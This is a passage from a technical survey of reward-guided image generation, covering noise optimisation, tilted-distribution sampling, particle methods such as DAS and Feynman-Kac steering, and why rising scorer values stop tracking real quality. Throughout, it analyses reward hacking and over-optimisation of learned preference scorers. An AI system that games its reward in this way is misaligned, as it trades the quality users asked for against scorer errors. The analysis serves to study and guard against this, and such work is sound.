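In the worked example above, a step of 0.5 along the gradient raised the score by about 0.4. A step of the same length in a random direction would typically change it by only 0.003, or 1/128 as much, because a random direction in 16,384 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

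The advantage grows over several steps. Random starting noises follow a standard normal distribution along any fixed direction, so only about one in 3.5 million lies more than 5 units out in that direction. At ReNO's settings, five steps can move the noise 6.6 units if the gradient always reaches the cap and keeps its direction. As in evolutionary search, the vector's length is a weak safeguard, because a noise of length 128 that moves 5 units at right angles to itself only grows to 128.1.

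This is also why gradients expose more of the scorer's errors. A score is the sum of real quality and error, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. A step raises whichever part rises more steeply, and nothing in the calculation separates them. In best-of-n, an error can only change which existing picture is chosen, while in gradient ascent it can change the picture itself. If the scorer slightly overrates bright red, best-of-4 can at worst choose the glowing bicycle it already has, but gradient ascent can start from the natural-looking one and make its frame redder with every step.

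Wallace and colleagues point out that a gradient applied directly to pixels can raise a classifier's score without visibly changing the picture, as in an adversarial attack. Changes to the noise have to pass through the base model, which usually turns them into visible changes in content. This rules out many meaningless pixel patterns, but not garish colours, which the base model can easily produce.

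### Do few steps and frozen weights prevent gaming?

Eyring and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated model with frozen weights should not show reward hacking if the noise stays near its normal distribution. ReNO therefore limits the number of steps, clips the gradient, regularises the noise and combines scorers.

They tested this by leaving one scorer at a time out of the optimisation and using it to check the results. On SD-Turbo, the held-out scorer scored the optimised picture higher in 80% of cases for CLIPScore, 90% for ImageReward, 91% for PickScore and 95% for HPSv2. This is good evidence that the gains are not specific to one scorer. But three of the four scorers are built on CLIP, so they may share errors that this test can't detect.

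Other results from the same paper count against the claim. Optimising for the aesthetic predictor raised scores but didn't always make the pictures look better. After optimisation, PixArt-α DMD had the highest scores of the three models in the leave-one-out test but the lowest colour accuracy. Optimising CLIPScore alone gave a higher CLIPScore than optimising all four scorers together (0.483 against 0.437), but the pictures matched their prompts less well.

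In an outside test, Chang and Ye optimised either PickScore or ImageReward and used the other as a held-out scorer. The table compares ReNO with ORIGEN, which adds random noise to its gradient steps, and ZeNOVA, their own gradient-free method. Each cell gives the optimised score, then the held-out score.

| Method | SDXL-Turbo, PickScore | SDXL-Turbo, ImageReward | DMD2, PickScore | DMD2, ImageReward |
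|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 21.54 / 0.53 | 1.05 / 22.88 | 20.45 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 21.43 |
| best-of-n | 23.19 / 0.89 | 1.69 / 23.28 | 22.05 / 0.89 | 1.65 / 22.17 |
| ReNO | 25.10 / 0.78 | 1.74 / 22.96 | 23.40 / 0.54 | 1.38 / 20.99 |
| ORIGEN | 24.23 / 0.93 | 1.82 / 21.18 | 21.86 / 0.25 | 1.27 / 19.70 |
| ZeNOVA | 23.46 / 1.03 | 1.81 / 23.36 | 22.64 / 0.92 | 1.77 / 22.40 |

ReNO's held-out score was lower than best-of-n's in all four runs. In the first, ReNO raised PickScore more than twice as much as best-of-n did but raised ImageReward only two-thirds as much. On DMD2 with ImageReward as the goal, ReNO's held-out score fell below that of the unoptimised pictures.

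These runs come from a paper on a competing method and used one scorer at a time, whereas ReNO recommends four, so they don't show that the full recipe fails. But they show that frozen weights are not enough on their own, and they suggest that combining scorers provides much of the protection.

The limits on movement are also loose. Two random noises in this latent space are typically 181 units apart, and fifty capped steps in a constant direction, with momentum, would cover about 205. The step limit would therefore allow the system to replace the picture completely, although real gradients change direction, and Eyring and colleagues observe that the final pictures keep many details of the first ones. Returning the highest-scoring picture of the run offers no protection either, because that picture is chosen by the scorers' total, whether or not the scores are accurate.

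### Faster ascent and gradient-free versions

Hwang and Sung (2026) made the ascent much faster in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*. At every step, their method replaces the noise and its gradient with the nearest vectors whose strength is spread over all frequencies, as in ordinary noise. On FLUX-schnell, 200 steps took about 232 seconds and raised the aesthetic score from 5.99 to 8.91, while ReNO reached 7.06 in about the same time. The new method had already passed ReNO's score after 60 steps, which took 70 seconds.

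Hwang and Sung held out PickScore, and because it stayed the same, they conclude that their method prevents reward hacking. But a gain of almost three points in aesthetic score with no gain in PickScore is weak evidence that the pictures became more appealing. They also compared the methods only at settings where PickScore had not fallen.

Gradient-free versions score many small random changes to the noise and move towards the ones that scored well. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) introduced one such method, ZeNO, and reports results competitive with or better than two gradient methods. ZeNO did less well in a later comparison by Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, which gave several methods 800 evaluations on SDXL-Turbo. ZeNO raised ImageReward from 0.76 to 1.26, slightly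 above best-of-n at 1.20, while the gradient-based ψ-Sampler reached 1.42.

### Networks that predict the optimised noise

All these methods start again for every picture. *Noise Hypernetworks* instead trains a second network, HyperNoise, to predict a useful change to the noise in one pass. The new noise is ε + f(ε, c), where f is the network's output, and training minimises the average of

½ · ‖f(ε, c)‖² − r(G(ε + f(ε, c), c), c).

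The first term penalises large changes, and the second rewards high scores. If f varies slowly with its input, the first term approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new noise distribution and the normal one. Because the base model is a fixed function, the distribution of pictures can't diverge further than the distribution of noise does. The predictor is a copy of the base model with a small set of trainable additions. Its output starts at zero, so training begins from ordinary noise.

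The team trained it on about 70,000 prompts with ReNO's four scorers, and tested it on GenEval with prompts it had not seen:

| Base model | Alone | With predicted noise | With ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | 0.76 (40 s) |

The predictor recovers about half of ReNO's gain and adds only a fraction of a second. Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint with the same scorers lowered its result from 0.70 to 0.67 with one denoising step and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four. Predicted noise raised the four-step result from 0.73 to 0.77. Eyring and colleagues attribute the difference to reward hacking in the fine-tuned model, which had no comparable penalty to keep it close to the original.

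HyperNoise still needs a scorer with gradients during training. Kim and colleagues removed that requirement with LeNO. For each starting noise, LeNO tries a group of random variations on the change it currently predicts, scores the resulting pictures and shifts its prediction towards the variations that scored above the group's average. The best change depends on the starting noise. When the team hid that noise from the predictor, so that it could learn only one change per prompt, its gains soon levelled off.

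| Method on SDXL-Turbo | Evaluations | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| HyperNoise | 2 | 5.38 | 21.95 | 0.94 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| best-of-n | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| LeNO with best-of-50 | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

With two evaluations, LeNO achieves 74% of the PickScore gain of best-of-800, but only 32% of the gain in aesthetic score. Choosing among 50 of its pictures beats best-of-800 on all three scores with an eighth of the evaluations. In each column, though, the same scorer guided the method and measured the result. On GenEval, which neither predictor used in training, LeNO raised SANA-Sprint from 0.67 to 0.70 and HyperNoise raised it to 0.71. LeNO therefore didn't keep the clear lead over HyperNoise that it had on the training scores.

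## Steering the picture while it is being denoised

ReNO and similar methods have to finish a picture before they can improve it. A system can also use the score while the sampler is still removing noise. It can nudge a half-finished picture towards a higher score, or run several pictures side by side, copying the high-scoring ones and dropping the rest. Most of these methods aim to sample from the same tilted distribution.

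### The tilted distribution

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the usual starting point. We look for the distribution q over pictures that maximises

(average score under q) − α · KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the base model's distribution for the prompt, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and α sets the price of moving away from p. Fine-tuning often uses the same objective, with β in place of α. Written as a sum over pictures, it is

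Σ q(x) · [r(x) − α · log(q(x)/p(x))] = −α · Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / (p(x) · exp(r(x)/α)) ).

Let Z be the sum of p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) over all pictures, and let

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z.

The objective then equals α · log Z − α · KL(q ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q = p* and positive otherwise. The best q is therefore p*, the tilted distribution.

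Suppose the base model can make only three pictures:

| Picture | Base probability | Score | Tilted, α = 1 | Tilted, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At α = 1, the weights are 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.25 × e¹ = 0.68 and 0.05 × e³ = 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 2.38, gives the fourth column. The average score rises from 0.40 to 1.55 at α = 1 and 2.74 at α = 0.5. The divergence from the base model also rises, from 0 to 0.68 at α = 1 and 2.37 at α = 0.5.

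Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because Z cancels it. But doubling every score has the same effect as halving α, so a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the scorer's scale.

If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average score by σ²/α at a divergence of σ²/(2α²). This is the most that Mroueh's upper limit allows at that divergence. For example, when α is half of σ, tilting raises the average by 2 standard deviations at a divergence of 2, while best-of-16 raises it by 1.77 standard deviations at a divergence of 1.84.

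### Errors in the target itself

A perfect sampler for p* would still reproduce the scorer's mistakes. Suppose picture C is oversaturated and deserves a score of 1, but the scorer gives it 3. This error raises its tilted probability from 0.09 to 0.42 at α = 1, and from 0.13 to 0.89 at α = 0.5.

Overrating a picture by e points multiplies its odds by exp(e/α), where α is the weight on the divergence term. A 2-point error therefore multiplies the odds by 7.4 at α = 1 and by 55 at α = 0.5. Best-of-n can multiply a picture's probability by n at most, however badly the scorer overrates it. The divergence term gives some protection against pictures that the base model almost never makes, but it doesn't distinguish a good picture from a bad one that is equally common.

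### Gradient guidance

The simplest way to steer towards high scores is to add the scorer's gradient to each denoising step:

1. The base model's network predicts the noise in the current mixture, and the sampler computes the clean estimate ẑ₀.
2. The decoder turns ẑ₀ into a picture, and the scorer rates it.
3. Backpropagation through the scorer, the decoder and one pass of the network shows how the score depends on each number in the mixture.
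4. The sampler takes its usual step and adds sₜ²/α times this gradient, where sₜ is the size of the fresh noise in that step.

If sₜ is 0.1, α is 0.5 and the gradient for one latent number is 0.3, the nudge is 0.1² / 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.006. Unlike optimising the starting noise, this method backpropagates through only one network pass at a time, so it also works with models that take 50 or 100 steps.

The nudge would be exact if it followed a different quantity, which Madhow and colleagues call the soft value:

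vₜ(zₜ) = log of the average of exp(r(x)/α) over all the pictures x that zₜ could still become.

Gradient guidance replaces this with r(ẑ₀)/α, the score of one estimated picture. The two values are nearly equal late in denoising. Early on, ẑ₀ is an average of many possible pictures, and its score can be very different from the average of their scores.

Suppose a noisy mixture could become a bicycle facing left or one facing right, and either would score 2, so the soft value at α = 1 is also 2. But ẑ₀ shows two faint, overlapping bicycles, and the scorer might give that picture 0. The system would then steer away from a promising mixture, or try to fix a flaw that the finished picture would not have. The scorer also learned from finished pictures, so blurred estimates fall outside its training distribution.

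Better estimates require more computation. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) notes that averaging over several sampled outcomes improves the gradient. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) completes the denoising from the current state each time it needs a score, which happens at 51 evenly spaced times. If the denoising steps are also evenly spaced, this adds about 25 full runs per sample. The paper demonstrates the method on a simple two-part distribution instead of pictures.

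### Several samples at once

Even with perfect soft values, exact sampling can be far too slow. Madhow and colleagues describe an exact method that proposes each denoising step from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(vₜ − B), where B is the highest possible value of r/α. In the worst case it needs e^(2B) proposals per step. ImageReward's scores lie between −2 and 2, so that is about 55 proposals at α = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at α = 0.1. Their own method replaces B with a lower cap learned for each state, which introduces a small error. For results similar to best-of-n, it needed a seventh as many queries to the base model on a two-dimensional toy problem and 20–40% fewer on a text model.

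Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, are the more common compromise. A particle is one picture in the making. A typical run works like this:

1. Draw k starting noises and denoise each with a stochastic sampler.
2. At a chosen step, estimate the clean picture for each particle and score it.
3. Give each particle a weight that grows exponentially with its score.
4. Draw k new particles from the old ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Strong particles are likely to appear several times and weak ones to disappear.
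5. Continue denoising. Fresh noise makes the copies drift apart.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains, then return all the pictures or the one with the highest score.

Suppose four particles score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1. With α = 1, their expected numbers of copies are 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, so the selection is mild. With α = 0.1, the best particle has 88% of the total weight, a concentration that researchers call weight degeneracy. There is then a 60% chance that all four new particles are copies of it, in which case the system uses the compute of four particles to explore continuations of only one.

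### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, treat many particle methods as versions of one scheme, Feynman–Kac steering. They call the weighting factor at each step a potential. The product of the potentials along a path must equal exp(r(x)/α), where x is the finished picture. With any potentials that meet this condition, the samples approach the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, but with few particles the choice of potentials affects the results.

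The difference potential favors particles whose score has risen since the last check. These rises add up to the final score if the count starts from zero. But a particle that reaches the maximum score early gets no further credit, because its score can't rise any more. The max potential avoids this by using the highest score so far, with a correction at the last step. Singhal and colleagues found that it produced images that matched prompts better than the difference potential did, but it could leave the particles less varied.

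Their main tests used ImageReward, four particles, 100 denoising steps and α = 0.1, with resampling at only five points so that copies had time to drift apart. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 include HPS, a held-out scorer from the same family as HPSv2:

| Method | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one picture | 0.44 | 0.187 | 0.245 | 2.4 |
| gradient guidance | 0.45 | 0.668 | 0.245 | 20 |
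| best-of-4 | 0.52 | 0.737 | 0.265 | – |
| Feynman–Kac, 4 particles | 0.54 | 0.898 | 0.263 | 8.1 |
| Feynman–Kac with gradients | 0.56 | 1.290 | 0.268 | 55 |

Gradient guidance raised ImageReward, the score whose gradient it followed, but left HPS unchanged and GenEval almost unchanged. Adding gradients to the particle method raised ImageReward by a further 0.39 points but GenEval by only 0.02. Selection without gradients raised all three measures.

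Across four versions of Stable Diffusion, best-of-4 achieved between 77% and 97% of the particle method's gain on GenEval. Singhal and colleagues report that the 0.8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four particles beats the larger SDXL in less time (9.1 seconds against 11.5). It scores higher on GenEval (0.63 against 0.56) and ImageReward, but lower on HPS (0.268 against 0.289).

Particles with a common ancestor share everything up to the moment of copying. A picture's broad layout emerges early, so late copies will usually differ only in detail. Lower α and more frequent resampling reduce variety further. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) steers by the scores of look-ahead samples and reports a much smaller loss of variety than with Feynman–Kac steering, although the loss still grows with stronger steering and more look-ahead samples.

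### Value-based decoding and blockwise selection

Soft value-based decoding (SVDD) applies the same idea to a single picture. At every denoising step, the system draws several possible next states, estimates the value of each and continues from one of them. Singhal and colleagues describe a version that always takes the highest-scoring state. This corresponds to the limit as α goes to zero, where the target includes only the highest-scoring picture the base model can make.

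Blockwise selection runs several continuations for a block of steps, say 20, keeps the best one and branches again from there. A block of one step gives value-based decoding, and a block that covers the whole run gives best-of-n. Longer blocks allow fewer choices, but those choices are better informed because the candidates have had more time to differ and the first choices depend on less blurred estimates.

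### DAS: particles, gradients and tempering

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combine these ideas in a method called DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling). Each particle takes a gradient-guided step. Its weight is then

[p(new | old) / m(new | old)] · exp( λ(new) · r̂(new)/α − λ(old) · r̂(old)/α ),

where r̂ is the score of the estimated clean picture, p is the probability of the step under the base model, and m is its probability under the guided sampler. The first factor corrects for the nudge. If guidance made a step much more likely than it would be under the base model, the particle loses weight.

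The tempering factor λ starts at 0, so early scores have no influence, and grows as the estimates sharpen. With the recommended setting, λ after j steps is 1.008ʲ − 1, capped at 1. It is 0.08 after 10 steps, 0.49 after 50 and 1 after about 87 of the 100 steps. Because λ reaches 1 before the end, the final target is still the full tilted distribution.

Kim, Kim and Park prove that averages over the particles approach those of the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. They also prove that tempering never raises an upper limit on the remaining random error, though this doesn't prove that the error itself always falls. Tempering also helped in their experiments. With the aesthetic predictor as the target, the untempered version lowered the held-out ImageReward score even with 32 particles. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high aesthetic and ImageReward scores,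 and the latents stayed closer to those the base model normally produces.

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 16 particles. One targeted the aesthetic score on animal prompts, and the other targeted PickScore on prompts from HPDv2. Both held out HPSv2 and ImageReward. DAS beat all the fine-tuned models on both target scores while keeping held-out scores and variety close to those of weaker gradient-guidance methods. When Kim, Kim and Park varied the number of particles from 1 to 128 with PickScore as the target, DAS had a higher held-out HPSv2 score than best-of-n for the same amount of computation.

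A further test allowed only 1,024 queries to the aesthetic predictor. The system fitted a substitute scorer to the answers and steered by that, using four particles. The comparison method, SEIKO, fine-tunes the base model against its own substitute. Each method came in two versions, which handle the substitute's uncertainty differently:

| Method | Version | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Variety, LPIPS | Variety, TCE |
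|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | UCB | 6.77 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 41.1 |
| SEIKO | UCB | 6.88 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 38.5 |
| DAS | Bootstrap | 6.73 | 1.27 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 40.6 |
| SEIKO | Bootstrap | 6.51 | −1.01 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 40.4 |

*SwiftExplorer* (2026) defines the two measures of variety. LPIPS compares how an image network responds internally to each of two pictures, and a higher value means they look less alike. Truncated CLIP Entropy (TCE) measures how widely a set of pictures spreads in CLIP's vector space. It is half the sum of the logarithms of the largest variances, so doubling the spread in one direction adds 0.69.

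The gap in ImageReward is the strongest result here. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so a system could raise its score with pictures that don't fit what the user asked for. SEIKO seems to have done this, while DAS reached nearly the same aesthetic score with pictures that still fitted the prompt. In another test, Kim, Kim and Park combined the aesthetic score with CLIPScore for the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog". DAS reliably included the dog when the aesthetic score's weight was below 0.9, while the fine-tuned models sometimes left it out.

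### What "without reward over-optimization" covers

The conference slides for DAS define over-optimisation by its symptoms, low variety and low scores from held-out scorers. By that definition, the experiments support the title's claim well for these base models and targets. But they can't show whether DAS avoids raising the score past the point where people see an improvement, because no people compared the pictures. HPSv2 may also share PickScore's errors, since both are built on CLIP.

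The good results depend on how a method approaches the tilted distribution, not only on choosing it as the target. The untempered version of DAS has the same target but over-optimised. AlignProp, a fine-tuning method, also over-optimised, even with a divergence penalty. Kim, Kim and Park explain that such fine-tuning tends to settle on a few high-scoring types of picture instead of covering the whole target.

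DAS used α = 0.01 for the aesthetic score and 0.0001 for PickScore, which it measures without the usual factor of 100. With both settings, if one picture scores 0.1 points higher than another on the usual scale, its probability relative to the other is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what it was in the base model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same lead in PickScore means that 52% of people would prefer the higher-scoring picture.

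If aesthetic scores vary by about 0.4 points within a prompt, as the gain from best-of-200 on SDXL suggests, the bell-curve formula gives a target gain of 16 points at α = 0.01, on a scale that ends at 10. Scores can't follow a bell curve that far out, but the target clearly puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring pictures. DAS stayed far below that level, so some of its protection probably comes from not reaching its target. In that case, more particles or better search could weaken it, although the held-out score was still rising at 128 particles.

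The developer also has to choose α. *DeRaDiff*, which adjusts the strength of the penalty during sampling in an already fine-tuned model, notes that too strong a penalty limits the improvement and too weak a one leads to reward hacking. Kim, Kim and Park recommend trying four values from 0.1 to 0.0001 and then searching near the best one. This search will favour a weak penalty if the developer judges "best" by the target score alone. MIRA, a later method that its developers compared with DAS, instead penalises changes in the picture itself.

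### Parallel tempering for rare high scores

Particle methods start from ordinary random noise, so they can miss high-scoring regions that few starting noises lead to. If one noise in 1,000 leads to such a region, a set of 16 particles misses it 98% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 particles to have a 95% chance that at least one starts from such a noise. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) argues that tempering during denoising can't fully make up for this poor start.

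The ψ-Sampler, one of the methods compared with LeNO, first searches for good starting noises. It makes a chain of small random changes guided by gradients and accepts or rejects each one. The chain can get stuck. For a prompt with four objects in set positions, it may find a noise that places two correctly and then reject every small change because each one lowers the score, even if further changes would raise it.

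The method of Oh and colleagues, PATHS, runs several chains at different temperatures T, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. A chain at temperature T uses αT in place of α, so hot chains accept lower scores and move around freely while the coldest chain stays with the real target. Every few steps (five in their illustrated run), neighbouring chains may swap their noises, with probability

min( 1, exp[ (r(hot) − r(cold))/α · (1/T(cold) − 1/T(hot)) ] ).

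If the hot chain has a higher score than the cold chain, the swap always happens. If its score is 0.5 lower, with α = 0.5 and temperatures 1 and 2, the swap happens 61% of the time. The coldest chain then supplies the starting noises for an ordinary particle method.

Oh and colleagues report that PATHS beats both DAS and the ψ-Sampler at placing objects in given boxes and at drawing a given number of objects, especially for complex prompts. Success at these tasks is easy to define, so a rare high score is usually deserved. A preference scorer may also give an image a rare high score by mistake, and PATHS would find that image just as efficiently.

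### Trust regions

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses weight degeneracy by changing where the particles go, so that less correction is needed afterwards. The method, TRI-TSMC, learns a "twisting function" that estimates how promising each partly denoised state is and makes promising next states more likely. The ideal twisting function is the average of exp(r/α) over all the final images the state could become, that is, the exponential of the soft value. With it, all particles would have equal weight and none would be wasted.

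Learning the twisting function from a few noisy samples can be unstable. TRI-TSMC therefore keeps each update within a trust region, so the new sampler diverges from the current one by at most ε. Within that limit, the best update raises the particles' weights to a power between 0 and 1. The method then fits the twisting function to the reweighted samples and repeats. Wang and colleagues report better target scores than other inference-time methods using the same amount of computation, for both images and text, along with a trade-off between quality and variety.

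In the three-picture example, suppose the target is the tilted distribution at α = 0.5 and ε is 0.68. The first update takes the square root of the weights, which gives the α = 1 distribution, with probabilities 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The next update starts from there and can move another 0.68. The trust region therefore limits each update but not the total distance from the base model. After enough rounds, the sampler would still return the overrated picture C 89% of the time.

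## Why a rising score stops tracking quality

Picture C took over the results in the three-picture example because the scorer gave it 3 points when it deserved 1. Any score can be split in the same way:

r(x, c) = q(x, c) + e(x, c),

where q is the picture's quality, expressed on the scorer's scale, and e is the scorer's error. The system sees only the sum, so a rise in r may come from q, from e or from both. Error gains ground for three reasons: selection favours pictures with lucky errors, optimisation reaches pictures the scorer never learned to judge, and gradients find patterns that move the score but not the viewer.

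### Lucky errors

Part of a winning image's lead in score comes from the scorer's error, as the best-of-n calculation showed. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, error accounts for half of that lead on average. Errors can average zero over all images and still average above zero among the winners. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the buyer is usually the bidder who overestimated the item's value most.

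Under these assumptions, quality keeps rising with n, but more slowly than the score. But if very large errors are more common than in a bell curve, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and with enough candidates the winner's quality falls back towards the average. It can't drop below the average as long as error is unrelated to quality, because a better image is still at least as likely to win as a worse one.

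Selection does real harm only if the scorer's large errors fall on bad pictures. Take again a flaw that appears in 1% of the base model's pictures and that the scorer always ranks first, and suppose that flawed pictures are 2 standard deviations below average in quality. A pool of n pictures contains at least one flawed picture with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last two columns give the winner's average quality in standard deviations, where 0 is the average unselected picture.

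| n | Chance of a flawed picture in the pool | Quality, random errors only | Quality, with the overrated flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.66 | −0.08 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.00 | −1.69 |

With the flaw, the selected picture's quality peaks at 0.79 at about 11 candidates, and by 64 the selected picture is slightly worse than one made without selection. The average score keeps rising as candidates are added. If the flawed pictures were of average quality, the selected picture's quality would still fall to 0.15 at 256 candidates, but it would not go below zero. A developer who tests with four candidates sees the flaw once in 25 prompts and may well dismiss it as bad luck.

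### Pictures the scorer never learned to judge

Best-of-n is affected only by the scorer's errors on pictures the base model generates. Refinement and gradient ascent can also produce kinds of pictures that the training votes barely cover. Suppose pictures with an attractive person usually won the votes, and most of those people were there because the prompt asked for them. The scorer would have had few chances to learn that an unrequested person is a fault, so a search that added people to landscapes would raise their scores.

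*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that a rising score stops tracking quality because each prompt has its own ceiling, which is the highest score among all the pictures people would find acceptable for that prompt. The paper illustrates the differences between prompts with 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts, whose score ranges clearly differ. Many training methods nevertheless minimise C − r, where r is the score and C is the same constant for every prompt. When C is above a prompt's ceiling, a model can raise the score past that ceiling only by producing pictures people would find unacceptable.

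The constant can't cause the problem by itself, because C − r has the same gradient whatever C is. The remaining argument is that plain maximisation has no stopping point, so a prompt that has reached its ceiling gets the same push as one that can still improve. The argument applies more directly to methods with a real fixed target, such as the tree search that backtracks until a picture passes a set score.

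### Patterns that move the score but not the viewer

Refining an image with the scorer's gradient can combine a huge number of tiny effects on the score. Suppose an image has 786,432 colour values between 0 and 1, and increasing any one of them raises or lowers the score at a rate of 0.001 points per unit. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, is invisible. If every change goes in the direction that raises the score, the total gain is 786,432 × 0.001 / 255, or about 3.1 points. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by only 0.003 points.

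Ye and colleagues argue that optimising the starting noise can raise the score while damaging the image, even though changes to the noise have to pass through the base model. They say that direct noise optimisation, the gradient method of Tang, Peng and colleagues, often raises the score through fine-grained changes that are hard to see at first but eventually produce visible artefacts and collapsed textures. Their own search prevents this by keeping the fine detail of the noise fixed. The coarse part of the noise, which controls layout and content, can still change, so the search can still exploit the scorer's errors in judging them.

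### When extra candidates start to hurt: results from text

The most precise work on the turning point concerns language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how performance in best-of-n for text commonly rises with n and then falls. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains this pattern for questions with right and wrong answers.

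Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With two candidates, the averages decide whether selection helps. With very many, the winner comes from the far end of the score range, so the group whose scores spread more widely takes over, even if its average is lower. For bell curves this gives four cases:

| | Right answers spread more widely | Wrong answers spread more widely |
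|---|---|---|
| Right answers score higher on average | accuracy rises steadily | accuracy rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers score higher on average | accuracy falls, then rises | accuracy falls steadily |

In the top right case, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 · (σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ),

where μ is a group's average score and σ its standard deviation. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is e², or about 7. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25 instead, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. A modest change in spread therefore separates a scorer that fails almost at once from one that few users would ever push too far.

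Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairings of a language model with a maths or coding problem, using 10,000 answers for each pairing. Right answers had the higher average score, and wrong answers often had the wider spread. The theory predicts that this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows. They also built a stopping rule that doesn't need to know which answers are correct. It fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treats the one with the higher average as the right answers, and stops once n passes the estimated n*, after at least 32 candidates. With a scorer that often caused reversals, the rule gave better accuracy than full best-of-n on the affected problems and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy was still rising.

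The amount of training data sets a separate limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for an idealised model that the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where σ is the spread of quality, K the divergence from the base model, M the number of comparisons behind the scorer, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K has the same form as Mroueh's limit. The other part means that no amount of searching can extract more than the votes contain. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the data become the tighter limit once n exceeds about 2.7 times the number of relevant answers in the training set. Since p is an idealised quantity, the formula doesn't tell a developer which n to choose.

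Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter scorer in place of human judges. They trained smaller scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers on 128 new prompts. For each small scorer, they recorded the highest true quality reached at any n. This peak grew in line with √log M at all three sizes, so adding data brings only small gains. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. For the smallest scorer, plain log M fitted about equally well. The pattern also held with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, though the fit was slightly looser.

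Their proof also helps distinguish quality levelling off from quality falling. It uses an ideal scorer, which scores each answer at its expected quality given all the comparisons. For this scorer, expected score and expected quality stay equal even after optimisation, so running out of data makes quality level off but never fall. Quality falls only if the scorer overrates the answers it scores highest.

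The scorer's errors matter more when the penalty on divergence is weaker. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares a language model tuned to an imperfect score with a model tuned to the true score, and finds that the effect of the imperfection grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The factor exp(e/α) for an overrated picture in a tilted distribution grows in the same way.

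These experiments all use text, and Yano and colleagues restrict their theory to problems with checkable answers. A prompt for four stop signs resembles such a problem, but most image requests have no single right answer, only better and worse ones. The reasoning about the top of the score range should still apply to images, though the values of n at which quality began to fall probably don't.

### Evidence from fine-tuned image models

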